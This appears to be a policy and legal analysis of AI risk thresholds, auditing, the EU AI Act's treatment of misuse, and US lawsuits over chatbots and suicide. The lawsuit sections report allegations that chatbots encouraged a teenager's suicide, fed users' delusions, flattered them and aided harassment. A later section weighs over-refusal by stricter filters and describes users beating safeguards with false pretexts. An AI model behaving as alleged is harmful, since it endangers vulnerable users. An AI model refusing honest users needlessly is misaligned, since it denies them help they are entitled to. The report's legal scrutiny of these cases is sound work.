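| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High" level) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
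| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 prevents the baseline from rising with each new chatbot. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold measures risk, since expected harm depends on how many people would try to use the model and how often they would succeed. Risk is closer to what the public cares about, but this threshold lets a company argue that a very capable model falls below it because few people want to build such weapons.

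None of the three weapons thresholds quantifies "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". OpenAI's framework aims to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51 people. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would meet that definition, but OpenAI designed its framework for disasters at least ten times as large. A company with such a framework needs lower thresholds for California than those in the framework.

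In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with a policy that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explained that tests could often neither confirm nor rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and that pausing alone would let less careful developers lead the frontier.

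Critics were unpersuaded, and in November a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The word "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the February change with its reasons. The complaint that the pledges were weakened is stronger, because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a cautious company could assume that it has. Anthropic's argument about competitors has merit, but it applies to every voluntary pledge, which is a reason for governments to set the thresholds.

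SB 53 may encourage large developers to word their frameworks vaguely, because it requires them to comply with what they write. They may weaken a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises to test every model with five attempts per task breaks the law if it makes only four, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" testing. Tesla had a similar problem in the Key Largo case, where the jury could learn from its manual exactly where Autosteer was not supposed to be used.

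### Who is standardising the terms

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that build the models, has published the most practical guidance on testing. Its reports have no legal force, but SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so the forum's wording could reach regulators without any national body voting on it. The companies know more than anyone about eliciting capabilities, and an outside committee would probably have written a worse guide. But the companies also save money if a small amount of elicitation is accepted as enough.

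The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does most of the US government's civilian work in this area. It has voluntary agreements to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the most important federal definition has been secret since June 2026. President Trump's order on AI security uses classified National Security Agency benchmarks to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for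 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is good reason for secrecy, since a published list of hacking tests would help companies train models to do well on them and might guide attackers. Secrecy causes little legal trouble while participation is voluntary. If Congress made the scheme compulsory, a company could argue that it lacked fair notice, as Chrysler did, unless the government told it privately where its model stood.

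Three bills before Congress would make something like it compulsory, though none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would let CAISI require companies to set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on growth without an agreed way to measure capability. A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more powerful successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. That would shift the definition from counting casualties towards a development that might lead to them.

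The international committee, ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI (SC 42), is further behind. It published its main vocabulary in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and that edition does not define a frontier model. Its guide to AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, measures risk against an organisation's objectives. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt that guide and the US government's framework to the largest models. They advise developers to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, and to consider effects on society as well as on the company. Their profile is voluntary, but it shows that a committee could correct the guide's narrow focus on the organisation without rewriting it from scratch.

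### What an Illinois auditor will need

Illinois's first audits are due early, in 2028. The California draft with the 100-person line would have required audits only from 2030, to give a young profession time to grow, and the legislature later removed the requirement. Some auditors will have had practice by 2028. The White House says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the companies have set January dates for standards on keeping models under control.

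An auditor needs a threshold that a model can fail. If a framework promises action when a model "significantly" helps novices, the company can call a rise in their success rate from 4% to 10% insignificant, and the auditor will have no text to cite against it. The company should therefore record what size of effect counts as significant, the number of attempts, the tools and the comparison group before the test. The auditor also needs to know which version the company tested, since a company can add tools or training between the test and the release.

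Access to evidence will be just as contentious. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check its reasoning. An auditor could solve this by giving the state the full report and the public a redacted one. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted originals of their published documents for five years.

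Auditors also have to be willing to lose a client. California's governor has ordered state agencies to speed up work on a new law that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois could accept only auditors on such a register. Otherwise, a company could hire the firm that has most often agreed with it, and the yearly audit would become a formality.

### Predictions

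If the patterns in how courts and regulators have treated older definitions also hold for AI, they lead to some fairly specific expectations.

| Earlier pattern | Prediction for frontier AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers outside a definition reach courts and regulators anyway | By the end of 2029, a developer will pay damages or a penalty over a hacking, weapons or loss-of-control incident that SB 53 did not require it to report | No developer has paid over such an incident by then |
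| Jurors need not accept a standard's division of roles | An American judge will let a jury hear that a developer followed its framework, but will not treat this as a complete defence | A court dismisses an injury claim solely because the developer followed its framework |
| Open-ended words postpone the decision until people are hurt | Before the end of 2028, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will not put numbers on their weapons thresholds unless a law or a serious incident forces them to | Two of the three do so unprompted |
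| Ambiguity protects companies from regulators more than from private claimants | The first state penalty for breaking a framework will concern a missed date or a false statement | The first penalty rests on a finding that vaguely described tests were too weak |
| Legislation prevails over private standards, but slowly | If a US law sets capability thresholds, companies will rewrite theirs to match, and the process will take more than a year | Regulators let companies keep conflicting thresholds, or the change takes less than a year |

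The prediction about ambiguity seems the most likely to be wrong. California's proposals would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the order would depend on the state's judgment of the danger rather than on the company's wording. The California DMV used a similarly broad power when it suspended Cruise's permits.

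## Misuse of AI systems

The weapons thresholds for frontier models address people who intend harm. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which also covers careless and mistaken users of high-risk systems such as hiring tools. In American courts, disputes over misuse mostly involve chatbots. OpenAI has raised misuse as a defense in a lawsuit brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

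### What the AI Act changed

The Act's definition has the same structure as Guide 51's, but adds a second source of misuse.

| | Guide 51 (2014) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the intended use | Information that comes with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use | The provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation |
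| What can lead to misuse | Readily predictable human behaviour | Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" |

Under the Act, as in the 1990 edition of Guide 51, advertising helps determine the intended use, but the Act does not fall back on generally understood patterns of use. A use that the provider's documents never mention is therefore at most foreseeable misuse, even if most customers use the system that way.

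The distinction between intended use and foreseeable misuse makes little difference for a system that is already high-risk, because the provider has to assess the risks of both. The provider also has to describe those risks in the instructions and design human oversight to reduce them. For example, a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon will predictably accept a hiring tool's ranking without reading the applications, so the provider has to plan for that. The distinction matters more when deciding whether a system is high-risk, since this depends largely on its intended purpose.

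The Act also uses "reasonably foreseeable" to describe behaviour where Guide 51 uses "readily predictable", which makes the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse partly circular. One of the Act's recitals uses the guide's phrase, so the drafters may not have meant to change anything, and a provider could cite the recital to argue for the narrower reading.

### A model with no narrow purpose

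Misuse is use outside a product's purpose, which is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model than for a kettle. Heating cooking oil in a kettle is misuse because a kettle is for boiling water. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, mark homework or discuss a divorce, and its developer markets it for that breadth. If its purpose is whatever people ask of it, almost nothing counts as misuse, even conversations that nobody at the company would defend. Defining its purpose as everything the usage policy doesn't forbid would let the company turn any harmful use into misuse by adding a line to the policy.

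The second reading is harmful because the Act places the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse on providers of high-risk systems, and a model is not a system. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting a model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy. Only developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks.

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model takes on the legal duties for high-risk systems. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through this case with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank. Their hypothetical tool uses an outside model, with no further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company is responsible for the finished tool but needs technical information that only the model's developer has,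 and the developer may keep it secret. For instance, the company might not know how the model behaves when applicants try to mislead it, although the law expects the company to foresee such attempts.

### Who does the misusing

Official texts assign the work of preventing misuse partly according to who commits it.

| Who misuses the system | Example | Official text | Who has to plan for it |
|---|---|---|---|
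| A careless user | A recruiter accepts every ranking unread | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | The provider |
| A business customer | A company ranks job applicants with a general chatbot | AI Act, rule on changing a system's purpose | The customer, who becomes the provider |
| An attacker | Someone seeks a model's help with a weapon | Drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Mainly the model's developer, voluntarily |

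NIST issued two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and January 2025. Both cover the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second draft gave more attention to other companies in the supply chain and to *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

The table has no row for a distressed teenager who is harmed while using a general chatbot. He is not an attacker, and he may be neither careless nor mistaken. General chatbots are also not usually high-risk systems under the Act.

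Barrett and colleagues take a better approach in their voluntary profile. They tell developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses", so a developer who follows the profile cannot leave abuse out of the analysis, whereas ISO 21448 lets carmakers leave out feature abuse. They also assign each task to whichever organisation in the chain has substantially more information or ability than the others. For the bank's hiring tool, that would often be the model's developer.

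The European Commission took a similar line in its February 2025 guidelines on the practices that the Act bans. It expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against misuse where the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to exclude banned uses in their contracts, but these exclusions do not replace the safeguards, which is close to Guide 51's rule about warnings.

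### Garcia: is a chatbot a product?

The law on foreseeable misuse developed mostly around products, so a plaintiff making a strict liability claim over a chatbot first has to show that the chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with an invented character on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the characters' words were protected speech and that the service was not a product.

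On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Lawyers differ on whether her ruling treated the chatbot as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says it did where the claims arose from the chatbot's design rather than from ideas or expression, while Mondaq reports that the question remained open.

The two accounts are consistent. Conway was deciding whether the complaint described a valid claim, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and left the evidence for later. Garcia could bring a product claim over the app's alleged failure to check users' ages, but not over a bad idea that a character expressed.

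The case never reached that stage. Conway refused to let the defendants take the question to the appeals court early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Garcia's lawyers had called the ruling historic in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which described the core issue as whether the model was a defective product that caused foreseeable harm to young people. The ruling helped later plaintiffs, but no jury has decided that question about Character.AI.

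### Raine: five words for misuse

Adam Raine, a Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The complaint called his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also alleged that OpenAI already had the technology to cut off conversations and used it when people sought copyrighted material, but not when they talked about self-harm. If that is true, the family can point to an inexpensive alternative design.

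The amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a breach of California's unfair competition law. TIME reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards. In July 2022, the company's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed the guidelines to say that the chatbot "should not change or quit the conversation", though it still must not encourage self-harm. TIME adds that the family must prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That requirement fits the allegation of deliberate misconduct, but strict liability does not depend on what the company knew or intended.

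In its November 2025 answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" for causing or contributing to the harm.

Of the five terms, only "unforeseeable use" could win the case outright for OpenAI. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages, because the jury divides the fault.

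It is also the hardest of the five to support. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm, which suggests the company expected some users to do so. OpenAI also says the chatbot directed Raine to help more than 100 times, which was possible only because its designers had prepared for such conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published that estimate after Raine's death, so it is weaker evidence of what the company knew when he was using ChatGPT.

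The terms of use help OpenAI more with the other four words, because they show that the company did not intend or authorise the conversations. But the Raines can ask why OpenAI did not enforce its own limit, as the Key Largo plaintiffs did with Tesla's manual. OpenAI also relies on a clause telling users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. That might matter if Raine had relied on a wrong fact, but the family's complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged him.

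OpenAI's strongest argument is about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's claim that Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT. Jurors who believed this could still find that the chatbot made things worse, but they would have a reason to reduce OpenAI's share of the fault or to find that the chatbot's design made no difference.

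### Court orders in 2026

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California joined Raine to 11 other suits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. Murphy did not rule on misuse, and he stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge took them over, which stopped any challenge to the complaints.

The plaintiffs who asked to coordinate the cases expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each one, so one judge's view of the terms of use could affect all 12. Their petition concentrates on design features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. That emphasis fits the distinction Conway drew in Florida between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it.

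Two of the lawsuits concern the same user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. The federal case is about Soelberg's suicide, and the state case is about his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal court to halt the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state courts dealt with the killing. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because he doubted that the state case would settle everything, Courthouse News reports.

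The two cases could show how much the effect of misuse depends on who brings the claim. If a jury decides that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, his fault will reduce what his estate recovers. His mother did not misuse it, so OpenAI could not argue to her heirs that she broke the terms of use, though it could still ask jurors to put most of the responsibility on him, as Tesla did with George McGee.

In another case, misuse is the basis of the plaintiff's claim rather than the company's defence. A woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. The first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is *negligent entrustment*, the tort of handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. To win on this claim, she has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that he was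 likely to misuse ChatGPT. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

None of these orders decides whether a user's misuse was foreseeable or whether the user's breach of the terms of use is a defence. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University could produce such a ruling. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment, which the plaintiff, a victim's widow, says cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

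National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) is premature in claiming that "we couldn't have known" no longer works as a defence. A company can foresee that some users will plan violence without being able to tell which ones. When the court decides whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, it may consider only whether the company could tell which users would do so.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate suits that share long identical passages. These suits will test the terms of use differently because the states never agreed to them, so OpenAI will find it harder to hold users' promises against the states.

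### When a user defeats the safeguards on purpose

OpenAI also argues that Raine deliberately worked around ChatGPT's safety filters by disguising his intentions (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). Such conduct might be feature abuse under the vehicle standards, but it would be foreseeable misuse under the machinery rules.

The best argument for calling it abuse is that the maker did its part by building a safeguard, and the user understood its purpose and lied to get past it. A pharmacist who sells medicine to a customer with a convincing false story has usually done nothing wrong. People can also invent any number of false stories, and each one the company blocks will resemble an honest question from a nurse or a novelist.

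Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month on a dangerous subject, and in 1,000 of them a person at risk gives an innocent but false reason for asking. A stricter filter stops 900 of these but also refuses 5% of the other 999,000, which is about 50,000 honest users, or about 55 for each risky conversation it stops. Those users may go to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, and some may need the answer.

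The best argument for treating jailbreaks as foreseeable misuse is that the industry expects them. AI companies pay people to try to get past their safeguards before each release, so they can hardly call it unpredictable when a customer succeeds. Getting past a chatbot's safeguards can also take much less effort than getting past a car's. The driver with the steering-wheel weight had to buy a device and clip it on, whereas a chatbot user may need only a few sentences. People in a crisis also often hide it, so a safeguard that works only if suicidal users are candid about their plans does not protect many of the people it is meant for.

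The second argument is better in most cases, though it should not make the company liable for every successful trick. The most useful test is the one for medical devices, which asks whether the maker has any reasonable means left to control the risk. A company would pass if it had never seen a particular trick and fixed the weakness promptly once it learned of it, but would probably fail, however often the user lied, if its own monitoring had repeatedly flagged him.

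In the Raine case, the test would focus on the guidelines that OpenAI changed before releasing GPT-4o. A chatbot that refused to discuss self-harm would have been harder to mislead over a long conversation. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, which is a serious reason for the change. But choosing a design that kept such people talking gave the company even more reason to prepare for those who would not be honest.

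### When AI agents act on one another

An *AI agent* is a system that plans and carries out actions, such as sending emails or making payments, with little human involvement. Agents increasingly interact with other agents, and these interactions can cause harm even when no person has misused either agent.

Suppose an employer's agent screens job applications and adjusts its scoring based on which applicants do well at interview. Thousands of applicants use their own agents to rewrite their applications after each rejection. The screening agent gradually gives higher scores to the phrasing those agents use, and people who write their own applications stop getting interviews. Everyone used their agent as its maker intended, the employer to screen applicants and the applicants to get help with their writing.

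Guide 51's definition depends on human behaviour, so it does not cover this. The AI Act's reference to other AI systems seems to, but it fits awkwardly because misuse must still be a "use" that departs from the intended purpose, and the employer is still using its agent to screen applications. The provider would gain little by arguing that this is ordinary use, since it has to assess the risks of ordinary use too.

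ISO 21448 describes this better. In its terms, the screening agent's inability to tell a good applicant from a well-coached application is a functional insufficiency, and the other agents' behaviour is the triggering condition. This places the shortcoming in the product, so nobody has to identify a misuser.

Interactions between agents are harder to foresee than to classify. If 1,000 different agents are on the market, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a provider cannot test them all or know how the other agents will change after their next update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the draft standards define "agent", and describes this as a deliberate choice because the Act regulates systems regardless of their architecture. The draft risk management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, but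 as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Making this list is more realistic than predicting every encounter. Although the maker of the screening agent could not have foreseen each applicant's agent, it could have recorded how the scoring changed and checked every month who had stopped getting interviews.

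Those records would also matter in a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, so a maker cannot simply blame the other agent. An American jury that divides fault by percentage would have to divide it among the companies and people behind the agents, because it cannot assign any to software. A company that kept no logs would find it hard to show that the other side's agent had started the problem.
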